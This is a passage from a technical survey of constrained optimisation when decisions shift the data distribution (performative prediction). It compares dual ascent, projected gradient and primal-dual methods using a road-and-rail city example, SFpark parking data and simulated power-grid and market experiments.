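Dual ascent updates the multiplier using the gradient of the *dual function*, which gives the lowest value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier. This gradient is the constraint value at the decision that minimises the Lagrangian. Once the data have changed, that decision is yₜ rather than xₜ, so the second minimisation is needed to find it. Wang and colleagues mention a version with only one minimisation per round, which updates the multiplier from xₜ and the old limits, but they found it hard to analyse and left it for later work.

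In the city, the cost doesn't depend on traffic, so both minimisations give λₜ units each of road and rail. With a starting multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the decisions happen to match those in the table above. With a step size of 0.25, the violations are 0.25, 0.16, 0.10 and so on, and add up to 2/3, twice the total for a step size of 0.5. If the multiplier starts at zero, the city first builds nothing and is one unit short. A multiplier that is too low gives a decision that breaks the old constraint as well as the new one.

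The convergence condition is also stricter. For a fixed objective it reads

ε_g(1 + ‖G‖²/γ²) < 2σ²/β_x,

where ‖G‖ is the largest singular value of G. In the city this allows up to 1.33 units of traffic per unit of road, slightly less than the 1.41 for repeated minimisation. The gap can be much larger. Let κ = ‖G‖²β_x/(γσ²), which is at least 1 and measures how unevenly curved the problem is. The general condition for dual ascent implies

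κεβ/γ + √κLε_g < 1.

If the curvature of the loss is 100 times greater in one direction than in another, κ is at least 100, so dual ascent tolerates at most a hundredth as much shift in the loss as repeated minimisation does, or a tenth as much shift in the constraint. Repeated minimisation finds the right multiplier for the current data every round, whereas dual ascent takes only one step towards it, and that step makes the least progress where the dual function is flattest.

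When the objective also shifts in response to the decision, Wang and colleagues' theorem requires the step size to exceed a positive minimum, a requirement that ordinary dual ascent doesn't have. They explain that the optimal multiplier moves with the data, so a multiplier updated in very small steps may lag behind it. Their proof tracks a weighted sum of the squared errors in the decision and the multiplier. An error in the multiplier adds a fixed amount to this sum through the decision, and a very small step doesn't reduce the multiplier's error enough to offset this.

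This shows that the proof fails for small steps, but the method can still converge. Suppose each unit of road or rail the city builds raises the unit price of building more of the same kind by 0.2. The theorem then covers only step sizes between about 0.006 and 0.010, but the method converges for every positive step size up to about 2.2 (own calculation). In this case, smaller steps only make it slower.

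### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Both methods aim for a stable point. With m constraints and a multiplier λ at the stable point, Wang and colleagues bound its distance from the optimal point by

2(L_zε + ε_g√m‖λ‖) / (γ(1 − Lε_g√m)²).

For fixed constraints, this reduces to the earlier bound 2L_zε/γ. The new term in the numerator grows with the multiplier, as the missing shift term does. The proof requires Lε_g√m < 1, which is stricter than the corresponding requirement for convergence when there are several constraints.

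When the constraints don't move, a proof can compare the stable and optimal points directly because both belong to the same feasible set. When the constraints do move, the optimal point may violate the constraint that the stable point induces. In the city, the optimal point (0.4, 0.8) provides 1.2 units of capacity, but the traffic at the stable point requires 1.33. Wang and colleagues therefore loosen the stable point's constraint by ε_g times the distance between the two points, just enough to admit the optimal point. They then introduce a third point, which has the lowest loss under the loosened constraint. The multiplier bounds how much the loosening can lower the loss, and strong convexity converts this into a bound on distance.

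For the city, the bound is about 1.6, while the true distance is 0.30. The optimal decision has length 0.89, so the bound would allow almost any reasonable plan, including building nothing. The bound is tighter when the response is weak. If each unit of road attracts only 0.05 units of traffic, the bound is 0.055 and the true distance is 0.019 (own calculation).

### One gradient step and a projection

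In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, *repeated projected gradient descent*. It takes one gradient step on the data from the current deployment, then projects the result onto the feasible set as measured on the same data:

xₜ₊₁ = P[xₜ − η∇E[ℓ(xₜ; z)]], where P projects onto {x : Gx ≤ ξ(xₜ)}.

The gradient treats the data as fixed, so it still omits the shift term. Projection requires only the current average limits, which the planner can estimate from the latest deployment without knowing D_g. For linear constraints, projection is a standard quadratic problem, so each round requires one gradient and one projection instead of the two full minimisations in dual ascent.

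The feasible set moves between rounds, so the convergence proof must show that projections onto it move only a little. Wang and colleagues prove that if the limits change by Δ, the projection of any given point moves by at most ‖Δ‖/σ. For the city, 0.25 more traffic moves the projection by at most 0.18.

With fixed constraints, the method converges whenever εβ/γ is below 1, which is less demanding than the condition for dual ascent. With moving constraints, the method's condition can be more demanding than dual ascent's. The table gives the largest response, in units of traffic per unit of road, for which each theorem guarantees convergence in the city (own calculation).

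| Method | Work per round | Largest response covered |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated constrained minimisation | One constrained minimisation | 1.41 |
| Repeated dual ascent | Two unconstrained minimisations | 1.33 |
| Repeated projected gradient descent | One gradient and one projection | 0.35 |

The last guarantee doesn't cover the city's actual response of 0.5. But if the planner starts with equal amounts of road and rail from the old data, projected gradient descent produces the same decisions as repeated minimisation, whatever the step size. The gradient step lowers road and rail equally, and the projection raises them equally until they meet the measured demand.

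This theorem also requires a minimum step size, but in this case it is because the constraint moves. Wang and colleagues explain that if the gradient step is small compared with the shift of the feasible set, the projection may worsen the objective value.

They present feasibility in every round as the method's main advantage over dual ascent. In their experiments they measure it by Gxₜ₊₁ − ξ(xₜ), which compares the new decision with the limits that the previous decision induced. The projection ensures that this is zero or negative, so by this measure the city never violates its constraint, even though it is short of capacity in every round of the table. For a safety constraint, the relevant quantity is Gxₜ₊₁ − ξ(xₜ₊₁), which compares the new decision with the limits that it induces itself. The method controls this quantity only to the extent that successive decisions are close.

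### Two goods and a street in San Francisco

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues test repeated minimisation and dual ascent on a simulated market with two goods. A seller chooses two prices to maximise gross sales, and a weighted sum of the prices must cover average production costs plus a margin. Demand for each good falls at a known rate as its own price rises. The price of the first good also shifts the upper end of the random part of its demand and the upper end of its production cost. Wang and colleagues vary the size of these shifts between runs.

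When both shifts are 0.7 per unit of price, both methods converge within a few rounds, though dual ascent is slightly slower. Neither converges when either shift is large. The theorem for repeated minimisation doesn't cover the 0.7 case, because the left side of its condition is about 1.5 (own calculation). This is further evidence that the condition is stricter than necessary.

Wang and colleagues describe the stable point in this run as close to the optimal one. From their formulas, the stable prices are about 2.9 and 5.1, and the optimal prices are about 3.8 and 4.9. Gross sales are about 4 percent lower at the stable point than at the optimal point (own calculation).

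The other experiment uses data from SFpark, a San Francisco programme that adjusted parking prices block by block to keep occupancy between 60 and 80 percent. Wang and colleagues take 10,224 samples from the 600 block of Beach Street. The decision is x, the change from a base price of 3 dollars an hour. The objective penalises deviations from 70 percent occupancy and rewards revenue, and expected total parking time may not exceed 5 + 0.5x. Repeated minimisation converges in a few rounds when drivers respond weakly to the price and diverges when they respond strongly. Dual ascent also converges when the response is weak, but more slowly.

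The 2025 paper reuses both models to compare projected gradient descent with dual ascent. In the market, projected gradient descent converges faster when the constraint reacts weakly. It meets the previous round's constraint in every round, while dual ascent violates it in most rounds. In the parking problem, dual ascent violates the previous round's constraint throughout the first 20 rounds.

The constraint depends on how drivers react to price, but the parking data supply only the starting distribution. Wang and colleagues assume that parking time falls by εx and try several values of ε. If the constraint binds, repeated minimisation must diverge once ε exceeds 0.5, because each round then overshoots by more than the last (own calculation). Whether the method works therefore depends on the value of ε, which the experiment doesn't estimate.

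The slope for occupancy does come from data. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, fitted a line to the block's initial and final prices and occupancies, and found that an extra dollar lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points. But SFpark raised prices on full blocks and lowered them on empty ones, so price and occupancy influenced each other. The same approach gave another block a positive slope, which would mean that higher prices attract drivers.

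*Evaluating the Impacts of Performance-Based Parking* (Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire, 2014) shows how misleading such data can be. An earlier study by Pierce and Shoup found that a 10 percent price increase went with a 4 percent fall in demand. Millard-Ball and colleagues simulated random demand that ignored price, applied SFpark's pricing rules, and got a larger apparent response of 5.6 percent. A block that is unusually full one month tends to return to normal the next, whether or not the price has risen. They then compared blocks just above and just below the occupancy levels that triggered a price change, and found no short-run effect of individual changes.

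Drivers may still respond over a longer period. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, reports in *SFpark Evaluation Shows Parking Easier, Cheaper in Pilot Areas* that the pilot areas met the occupancy target 31 percent more often, and Millard-Ball and colleagues found measurable changes in the programme's second year. A slow response is a problem for all three methods because they assume that each round's data show the full reaction to the current decision. Ray and colleagues estimate that on Beach Street about 4 percent of the remaining adjustment happens each week. At that rate, only 28 percent of the response would appear in the eight weeks that SFpark usually left between price changes, and a planner would have to wait about 55 weeks to see 90 percent of it before re-solving (own calculation).

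## Primal-dual methods that settle at a stable point

The methods of Wang and colleagues cover linear constraints, and two of the three solve a full minimisation problem after every deployment. The biased primal-dual method from the city example is also designed to reach a stable point, but it takes only one gradient step per round and extends to nonlinear constraints.

### Equilibrium points

Wood and Dall'Anese study problems that minimise an expected payoff over x and maximise it over y, where the data depend on both variables. A Lagrangian has this form, with the decision as x and the multiplier as y. A *saddle point* is a pair where changing x alone cannot lower the payoff and changing y alone cannot raise it. An *equilibrium point* is a saddle point of the problem with the data distribution fixed at the one that point induces. For a Lagrangian, this is a stable point together with its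 multiplier. The city's equilibrium point is 2/3 of a unit each of road and rail, with a multiplier of 2/3.

An equilibrium point exists under the mild conditions that the payoff is convex in x and concave in y, the allowed sets are convex and bounded, and the distribution map is continuous. Uniqueness requires more curvature. If the payoff curves upward in x and downward in y by at least γ, its gradients change by at most L per unit change in the variables or the data, and εL/γ < 1, then there is exactly one equilibrium point, for the same reason that retraining converges when the feedback is weak. The saddle point of the full problem, which accounts for the effect on the data, then lies within εL/γ times the diameter of the allowed set of this equilibrium. This bound is loose, since at εL/γ = ½ it only places the two points within half the diameter of each other.

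The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary Lagrangian, which is linear in λ and so has no curvature in that direction. The usual fix is to subtract a small penalty ½νλ². The curvature γ is then the smaller of ν and the curvature of the loss. In the city example, the gradients change by 1 per unit of traffic. The uniqueness proof uses L only for this rate, so L = 1 and the condition becomes ν > ε = 0.5, which is a heavy penalty.

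### How close the stochastic algorithm gets

Let z stand for the decision and the multiplier together, and z̄ for the equilibrium point. The algorithm of Wood and Dall'Anese steps down the sampled gradient in the decision and up in the multiplier, then projects both onto their allowed sets. With exact gradients and a small enough step size η, each round shrinks the distance to z̄ by at least a factor r < 1. With gradient errors of typical size v,

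E‖zₜ − z̄‖ ≤ rᵗ‖z₀ − z̄‖ + ηv/(1 − r).

Reducing the step size doesn't make the last term vanish. For small η, 1 − r is about η(γ − εL), so the term approaches v/(γ − εL) (own calculation). The bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where the errors have the same direction every round. If the samples estimate the ordinary gradient without bias, the errors partly cancel. Wood and Dall'Anese show that with step sizes falling as 1/t, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium point also falls as 1/t.

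They also bound the error in a single run when the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution. For 99 percent confidence, the noise term grows by a factor of about 8 if the tails are like a normal distribution's and about 29 if they are exponential (own calculation from their formula).

In Wood and Dall'Anese's experiment, two companies set prices at electric-vehicle charging stations in three regions. Each company wants to earn more than the other, and raising a price by one unit moves 0.3 units of demand to the rival. Each company's own quadratic cost supplies the curvature that a Lagrangian lacks, so the experiment doesn't test the method on constraints. It also isn't a strong test of the difference between the equilibrium point and the saddle point, because rescaling demand to mean zero, as the experiment does, puts both points at a price change of zero (own calculation).

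A follow-up, *Online Saddle Point Tracking with Decision-Dependent Data* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2022), lets the payoff and the distribution map change over time. If the equilibrium point moves by at most Δ per round, the algorithm eventually stays within Δ/(1 − r) of it, where r again depends on the step size. Halving a small step size roughly doubles this bound, because the algorithm falls further behind the moving equilibrium.

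### Constraints measured on a live system

Lauand and Dall'Anese apply the same idea to engineered systems whose outputs an operator can measure. The output y depends linearly on the decision, the users' reaction, and outside disturbances. Each induced constraint limits the average of a convex function of this output. The costs, constraints and disturbances may all change from round to round.

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

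1. Deploy the decision and measure the output, with some sensor error.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian at the measured output, take a step against it, and project the decision onto its allowed set.
3. Move each multiplier by η(g − νλ), where g is the constraint at the measured output.
4. Project the multipliers so that none is negative and their sum is at most a chosen cap.

The operator needs to know how the decision affects the output when the users' behaviour is held fixed. It doesn't need a model of the disturbances or of the users' reaction, because the measured output already reflects both.

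Lauand and Dall'Anese bound the long-run mean squared distance to the stable point and its multiplier:

ηρ_a + ρ_b + (ρ_c + ρ_d)/η + 4ρ_c/(mη²) + a cross term.

The cross term is zero if the stable point doesn't move. The margin m is the curvature minus Lε, so it shrinks as the feedback strengthens. All four constants ρ are divided by m.

| Constant | Source of the error | Effect of halving the step size |
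|---|---|---|
| ρ_a | Randomness of the data | Halves its term |
| ρ_b | Sensor errors | Leaves most of its term unchanged |
| ρ_c | Movement of the stable point between rounds | Multiplies its terms by two to four |
| ρ_d | A cap on the multipliers that is too low | Doubles its term |

With perfect sensors, a fixed problem and a high enough cap, only the ηρ_a term remains, so small steps bring the algorithm as close to the stable point as the operator likes, as is usual for stochastic gradient descent. If the stable point moves, the operator must balance averaging out noise against tracking the point.

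The sensor term remains even with small steps because the theorem limits the size of the sensor errors but not their direction. For example, a gauge that always reads 2 percent low introduces the same error every round. Even errors that average to zero can have a lasting effect when the constraint is curved, as in the power-grid simulation below.

### A cap that is too low

When decisions change the data, the operator can only guess the bound that Slater's condition gives on the multipliers. Suppose the city's planner computes it from old data. Building (0.6, 0.6) costs 0.36 and leaves 0.2 units of slack, while the optimum on the old data costs 0.25, so the multiplier is at most (0.36 − 0.25)/0.2 = 0.55. This bound is correct for the old data, where the multiplier is 0.5, but too low for the stable point, where the multiplier is 0.667.

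With the cap at 0.55, the biased primal-dual method settles at (0.55, 0.55), and the city is permanently 0.175 units short. In general, a cap b below 2/3 leaves a shortage of 1 − 1.5b (own calculation), whatever the step size. At the capped point, the constraint violation raises the multiplier at each update and the projection returns it to the cap. A smaller step only makes both movements smaller.

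In the city, the wrong cap displaces the multiplier by the same amount for any step size at which the method converges. The term ρ_d/η suggests a worse error, one that grows as the steps shrink, but here that growth is an artifact of the proof. The proof lets the wrong cap displace the multiplier by the full shortfall every round, while the algorithm corrects only a fraction of about ηm.

A high cap on λ avoids this, but it increases the harm from sensor errors and can make the convergence condition harder to meet. The gradient of the Lagrangian contains λ times the gradient of the constraint, so if the constraint is curved, L increases with the cap.

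### What the penalty costs

When the multiplier settles strictly between zero and its cap, the penalty leaves a permanent violation of νλ, because the multiplier stops moving only when g equals νλ on average. In the city example, where the shortage is 1 − 1.5λ, the multiplier settles at λ = 1/(1.5 + ν) (own calculation).

| Penalty ν | Multiplier, and units each of road and rail | Permanent violation |
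|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.662 | 0.0066 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row is at the threshold of the uniqueness condition, ν > 0.5. At that penalty, the city builds exactly what it would have built from old data and has the same shortage. So the theory applies to the city only when the penalty is large enough to cancel the multiplier's entire correction.

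The algorithm itself converges to (2/3, 2/3) without a penalty, as the earlier calculation showed. The curvature of the building cost and a constraint that responds to the decision are enough to stabilise the multiplier. Wang and colleagues use this in their analysis of dual ascent, where linearly independent constraints replace the penalty. That argument doesn't apply to general nonlinear constraints, which may be redundant or nearly so.

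A planner who wants to keep the penalty can compensate by tightening the constraint. If the multiplier is capped at b, the planner can require g + νb ≤ 0 instead of g ≤ 0. Whenever the multiplier λ settles between zero and the cap, E[g] = ν(λ − b), which is at most zero, so the original constraint holds (own derivation). For ν = 0.1 and b = 1, the city aims for 1.1 units before extra traffic and builds 0.6875 of each. It then has 0.03 units to spare, at a cost about 6 percent above that of the unpenalised stable point. A very large cap makes this margin expensive.

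### The power-grid simulation

Lauand and Dall'Anese test the algorithm on a simulated group of small power assets that an operator runs as one plant. The group has three solar units, three loads that respond to price, and three loads that the operator can't influence. The decision is the output of each solar unit and a price incentive for each responsive load, six numbers in total. One unit of incentive changes the three responsive loads by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 units of power, on top of random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3.

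Total power at the grid connection must equal a target on average, and its expected squared deviation from the target may not exceed 0.3. The target swings 0.8 above and below −6 every 1,500 rounds, where negative numbers mean consumption. The sensor error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.005, a penalty of 0.02 on both the decision and the multipliers, and a cap of 15.

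After an initial period, the algorithm follows the moving stable point with a bounded error. Lauand and Dall'Anese plot this error and the objective, but not the constraint values. The simulation does not satisfy their theorem's condition that Lε be below the penalty of 0.02. The gradient for each price contains the load, so L is at least 1, and with ε = 0.6, Lε is at least 0.6, or 30 times the limit (own calculation). The method evidently works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

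Sensor errors can also bias a constraint. The random variation of the three loads alone contributes 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 to the expected squared deviation, which leaves 0.03 of the 0.3 limit for everything else. The sensor error adds another 1/12, or 0.083, to the measured value, so the algorithm measures at least 0.353 even when the average power is exactly on target. The multiplier for this constraint keeps rising until the penalty stops it, at 0.053/0.02 = 2.7 or more (own calculation). This is fairly harmless here because the decision can't change the variance, so the extra weight just holds the average closer to the target. An operator that could reduce the variance at a cost would pay to remove variation that existed only in the sensor.

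A more serious problem is that the constraints hardly influence the prices. In this model, a price changes the total power only through the consumers' response, which the ordinary gradient leaves out, so the gradient of both power constraints with respect to price is zero. The multipliers can adjust the solar units, but they affect the prices only through a projection that limits the size of the whole decision. An operator who introduced price incentives to balance the grid would get prices chosen almost entirely to minimise the cost of the incentives (own derivation).

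### Several decision-makers with a shared constraint

In a market, the data may respond to the decisions of several firms at once. Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024), study n players who each minimise their own expected cost. Each player's decision can affect the other players' costs and data. The players also share constraints of the form Σgᵢ(θᵢ) ≤ 0, such as a limit on the total quantity that a market can absorb. These constraints don't depend on the data, so the shift in the data affects only the costs.

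At a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can lower its expected loss by changing its own decision, taking into account how that change affects its data. At a *performative stable equilibrium*, no player can do so if the data distributions stay fixed. These correspond, respectively, to the optimal and stable points for a single decision-maker.

For identical players who all influence the data equally, the conditions are simple. Let μ measure how strongly the players' gradients pull their decisions back towards equilibrium, a counterpart of strong convexity. A unique stable equilibrium requires Lε/μ < 1, and a unique Nash equilibrium requires 2Lε/μ < 1. If each cost changes by at most G per unit change in the data, the two equilibria are at most

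Gε/(μ − Lε)

apart. Yan and Cao describe this as the first such bound for games. Earlier proofs for a single decision-maker relied on one strongly convex objective, and a game has no such joint objective. With n identical players, their general formula actually gives √n·Lε in the denominator instead of Lε, but the argument from their own uniqueness proof recovers the smaller term (own derivation).

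The uniqueness and distance results hold only for equilibria with a common multiplier, a condition that the definitions don't include. The algorithm also searches for this kind of equilibrium. Suppose a road agency and a rail agency pay ½x₁² and ½x₂² to build x₁ and x₂, and together must build one unit. Traffic doesn't react to their choices. If the rail agency builds 0.9, the road agency's cheapest permitted choice is 0.1, and given that choice the rail agency must build 0.9. The same holds for every other way of dividing the unit, so there are infinitely many equilibria by the definition, but only (0.5, 0.5) has the same multiplier for both agencies (own example).

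In the algorithm, players talk only to their neighbours in a network. Each keeps estimates of everyone else's decisions and its own copy of the multiplier, and averages both with its neighbours' versions. It deploys its decision, samples the resulting data, and takes a step against the ordinary gradient. With step size ηₜ, the updates for the decision and the multiplier are

θᵢ ← Π[θᵢ − ηₜ(∇Jᵢ + ηₜ∇gᵢᵀλᵢ)]

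λᵢ ← max(0, (1 − ηₜ²)λ̂ᵢ + ηₜgᵢ(θᵢ)),

where Jᵢ is the player's cost and λ̂ᵢ is the average of the neighbours' multipliers. Yan and Cao measure regret against the stable equilibrium, with the data and the other players held there. With step sizes of order 1/√t, they state that regret and cumulative violation both grow no faster than T^(3/4), the same order as in games without feedback.

The algorithm as printed doesn't achieve this rate when the shared constraint has a positive multiplier at equilibrium. The decision update multiplies λ by the step size twice, so the effective multiplier for each player is ηₜλ. To keep ηₜλ constant as the steps shrink, λ would have to grow as 1/ηₜ, but the proof treats the equilibrium multiplier as a constant. In the example with two agencies, step sizes proportional to 1/√t leave each agency with at most 0.25 units instead of 0.5. The city is short by at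 least half a unit in every round, so the cumulative violation grows in proportion to T (own calculation).

Using λ directly in the decision update would fix the example. The factor 1 − ηₜ² then acts as a penalty of size ηₜ on the multiplier. The violation this penalty causes disappears as the steps shrink, which makes it better than a fixed penalty.

Yan and Cao's simulations do show the average violation approaching zero, so they may have scaled the multiplier differently or used constraints that had little effect. In one simulation, five firms sell to three markets with limited capacity. At feedback strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the algorithm ends within about 10 percent of the Nash equilibrium, and total revenue is nearly the same. In the other, three ride-hailing platforms compete in eight areas. The platforms offer fewer rides and earn less as feedback gets stronger, and the gap between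 the equilibria becomes noticeable at a strength of 0.3. Yan and Cao place the areas in New York, although the dataset they link to is for Boston, and they draw the capacities and costs at random.

### Populations that respond gradually

All of these methods, like those of Wang and colleagues, assume that people respond immediately. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one example, a political party adjusts its platform to win votes, and voters' opinions shift gradually in response. The party can poll voters today, but it cares about where their opinions will settle by the election.

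In their model, each person's next state depends on the previous state, the current decision and a fixed personal characteristic. If the decision stays the same, the population approaches a final distribution, and at most a fraction ρ of the remaining distance survives each round. Let Vₜ bound the distance between the current distribution and the final one for the current decision. In the simplest case,

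Vₜ ≤ ρVₜ₋₁ + ρε‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖,

where ε is the sensitivity of the final distribution. Waiting reduces the lag, and changing the decision adds to it. The error that the lag causes in the gradient is at most proportional to Vₜ.

The algorithm of He and colleagues uses current samples but adds a term for the distribution shift under the population's final response, which the decision-maker has to know or estimate. Over T rounds with steps of order 1/√T, the average squared gradient of the long-run risk falls as 1/√T, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on nonconvex problems without feedback. The decisions change slowly enough for the population to keep up, so errors from the lag don't accumulate faster than sampling errors.

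Their problem has no constraints. Adding one means also specifying when it has to hold. Suppose the city builds (0.5, 0.5) from old data, and traffic closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round. The first measurement shows a shortage of 0.025, but the shortage eventually reaches 0.25. A planner who tolerates a shortage of 0.03 would stop after that measurement and later miss the requirement by about eight times the tolerance. If the planner re-solves every round, the shortages start at 0.025 and shrink by 7.5 percent a round. They still add up to 1/3, as they do when traffic responds at once (own calculation).

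If the constraint changes by at most K per unit change in the data, the measured and long-run values differ by at most KVₜ. Summing the recursion bounds the total difference over all rounds by

K(V₀ + ρε × total movement of the decision)/(1 − ρ) (own derivation).

With steps of order 1/√T and bounded multipliers, the total movement is at most of order √T. The lag then adds at most order √T, which is sublinear, to the long-run cumulative violation. The constant can be large, though, since 1/(1 − ρ) is 25 at the 4 percent a week that Ray and colleagues estimated for parking on Beach Street.

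The multiplier is harder to control because it keeps rising while people are still responding. Suppose the city pays commuters to make one unit of trips by rail. A payment of x costs ½x² and eventually produces x units of trips, but only 4 percent of the remaining gap closes each week. The planner knows the final response, includes the correct shift term and updates the payment weekly. With a step size of 0.5, the payment and the multiplier oscillate, and the oscillations take about 970 weeks to halve. With a step size of 0.05, they take about 150 weeks. If commuters responded at once, the larger step would be much better and would halve the error in about five weeks (own calculation). A planner would therefore need to estimate how quickly people respond, as well as how strongly, before choosing a step size.

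## A primal-dual algorithm that learns how the data respond

The primal-dual methods above converge to a stable point because they leave out the shift term. Yan and Cao estimate this term while the algorithm runs, to target the optimal point instead. Their constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 is fixed and known, so only the objective depends on the induced data. The multiplier step can therefore use the exact value of the constraint, and the algorithm needs samples only for the gradient of the performative risk.

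### A response along a straight line

Yan and Cao assume a location family, Z = Z₀ + Aθ, where Z₀ is what the data would be at θ = 0. In the city, Z is the extra traffic and A = (0.5, 0) for road and rail. Each unit of road therefore adds 0.5 units of traffic, whether it is the first or the tenth, and rail adds none. Building changes the average traffic but not its variability.

For the lender, the assumption means that a new rule moves every applicant's features by the same amount, however far the applicant is from the cut-off. The assumption can't describe a rule's effect on default itself, because default is either 0 or 1 and a shift of 0.1 would turn a 0 into 0.1. It therefore excludes the example that introduced the field, in which a bank's high interest rates cause defaults.

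More data can't correct a wrong model of how the data respond. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, bound the excess risk by twice the sum of a statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a misspecification error, which doesn't. In a version of their coin example, suppose an analyst predicts θ under squared loss, and the coin then comes up heads with probability ½ + 0.2θ + 0.1θ². If the analyst fits a straight line to this response, they end up at θ = 0.81 even with unlimited data, while the optimum is 1. The error raises the performative risk only slightly here, from 0.200 to 0.205 (own calculation from their formulas). Lin and Zrnic argue that a slightly wrong model often beats derivative-free methods because it needs far fewer samples.

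### One round of the algorithm

Neither A nor the distribution of Z₀ is known at the start. The algorithm first deploys θ = 0 and stores n samples of Z₀. Each round then has five steps:

1. Deploy θₜ and draw one sample, Zₜ.
2. Choose a random perturbation uₜ, deploy θₜ + uₜ, and draw one sample, Z′ₜ.
3. Update the estimate of A: Âₜ = Âₜ₋₁ + ζₜ(Z′ₜ − Zₜ − Âₜ₋₁uₜ)uₜᵀ, with step size ζₜ.
4. Shift each stored sample to where the estimate places it under the current decision, Z₀ + Âₜθₜ. Average ∇_θℓ + Âₜᵀ∇_zℓ over the shifted samples and call the result hₜ.
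5. Update the decision to θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − η(hₜ + λₜ∇g(θₜ))] and the multiplier to λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(g(θₜ) − δηλₜ)).

The constant δ sets a small penalty on the multiplier. Since Yan and Cao choose η = 1/√T, the penalty shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, unlike the fixed penalty of Lauand and Dall'Anese.

Step 3 is least squares, one observation at a time. On average, Z′ₜ − Zₜ equals Auₜ, and the update reduces the gap between this difference and its predicted value. In the city without noise, with Â = (0, 0) and ζ = 0.5, perturbing road and rail by (1, −1) raises traffic by 0.5, and the estimate becomes (0.25, −0.25). The entry for rail is wrong because a single perturbation can't separate the two effects. A second perturbation, (1, 1), also raises traffic by 0.5. The estimate predicted no change, so the update moves it to (0.5, 0), which is correct. Performative gradient descent failed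 to separate the effects of road and rail in the same city because its past deployments had always moved them together.

The estimator comes from *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), which studies several decision-makers who influence each other's data. With step sizes that fall as 1/t, the expected squared error of Â falls at the same rate. For d decision parameters, the paper's method needs on the order of d/τ rounds to bring the squared distance from the solution down to τ. That order would be 1/τ if A were known, and it is d²/τ² for a derivative-free method.

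Small perturbations make learning slow. If traffic and the perturbations both have a standard deviation of 0.1, ordinary least squares needs about 800 rounds to reduce the standard error of each slope to 0.05. With perturbations ten times larger, it needs about 11 (own calculation). But a perturbation of that size could cancel the city's entire road programme for a round.

In step 4, Yan and Cao compute the gradient from stored samples, whereas *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* uses the current sample Zₜ. Stored samples give a smoother gradient, but their error is the same in every round. If the mean of the first 1,000 samples happens to be too high, that error affects every later gradient, so n has to grow with T.

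Stored samples can also go out of date. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point out that earlier work on performative regret assumes a fixed distribution map, while real populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. If the city's ordinary traffic grows after the initial samples are taken, the gradient does not reflect the growth. The estimate of A is less affected, because both samples in a round contain the same growth, which cancels from their difference if the two deployments are close together in time (own derivation).

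### The curvature that the proof needs

The analysis requires a strongly convex performative risk. To ensure this, Yan and Cao assume that the loss has curvature of at least γ_θ in the decision and γ_z in the data, and that

γ_θ − β²/γ_z > 0,

where β limits how fast the loss's gradient in θ changes with the data. If the decision moves by a and the data by b, the loss has curvature of at least γ_θa² − 2βab + γ_zb², and the condition makes this positive for every a and b other than zero. In a location family, the decision and the data move together along a straight line, so the risk curves upward however large A is. The stable-point methods, by contrast, need a limit on the sensitivity ε.

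Many ordinary losses fail the condition. For the squared error ½(Z − θ)², all three constants are 1, so the left side is zero. Excluding A = 1 makes sense because predictions are then self-fulfilling and the risk is flat. But the condition also excludes A = 0.5, where the risk has a curvature of 0.25 and poses no difficulty (own calculation).

*Outside the Echo Chamber* notes that the logistic loss, a natural choice for a lender, isn't strongly convex in the features. The paper guarantees a convex risk for this loss only when ε is at most γ/(2β), where γ is the loss's curvature in θ. But in the paper's credit simulation, a method that estimates A still worked at ε = 100, far above this limit, and lost only a little accuracy. A loss that fails this sufficient condition may therefore still be manageable.

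Strong convexity in the data also conflicts with another of Yan and Cao's assumptions, that the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data. A strongly convex function gets steeper without limit, so both can hold only if the data are bounded. That rules out normally distributed noise, which both of their experiments use.

### The guarantee and the number of deployments

Yan and Cao prove that with n = √T initial samples, regret and cumulative violation both grow no faster than √T, the same order as for primal-dual methods on data that don't respond to decisions. The algorithm uses √T + 2T samples in total. For T = 1,000,000, that is 2,001,000 samples, and the average regret per round is at most a constant times 0.001.

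The first 1,000 samples come from a single deployment, but each of the other 2,000,000 requires its own deployment. A lender that introduced a new rule every month would need about 167,000 years to collect them. The method suits systems that can change a decision many times a day and whose users respond immediately.

When the constraint is known, it may be possible to reach the same rate with less exploration. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes deploying n random decisions, fitting A once by least squares, collecting n more samples at θ = 0, and minimising the estimated risk offline. With high probability, the excess risk is then bounded by a term proportional to 1/n. If n = √T, exploration adds regret of order √T, and the remaining rounds add at most about T/√T = √T. The offline problem can include the constraint g(θ) ≤ 0, so every deployment after the exploration satisfies it (own derivation).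 For a million rounds, this method uses 2,000 samples for learning, while Yan and Cao's algorithm uses a million perturbed deployments.

### Regression and a portfolio

Yan and Cao compare their algorithm with two others in simulations of 1,000,000 rounds and average the results over 100 runs. One is the biased primal-dual method, which omits the shift term. The other is given A from the start.

The first simulation has ten linear regressions on a random network, each with three parameters. The constraints keep the parameters of connected regressions close together, and each regression's parameters shift the outcomes it predicts. The second simulation is the investor's portfolio problem, with ten assets and a limit of 30 percent on each holding.

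Both simulations use sensitivities of 1 and 10 and give the same pattern:

| | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Cao's algorithm, relative average regret | About 0.001 | About 0.001 |
| Without the shift term | Worse | Levels off at a constant |
| Average violation, every method | Zero or below | Zero or below |

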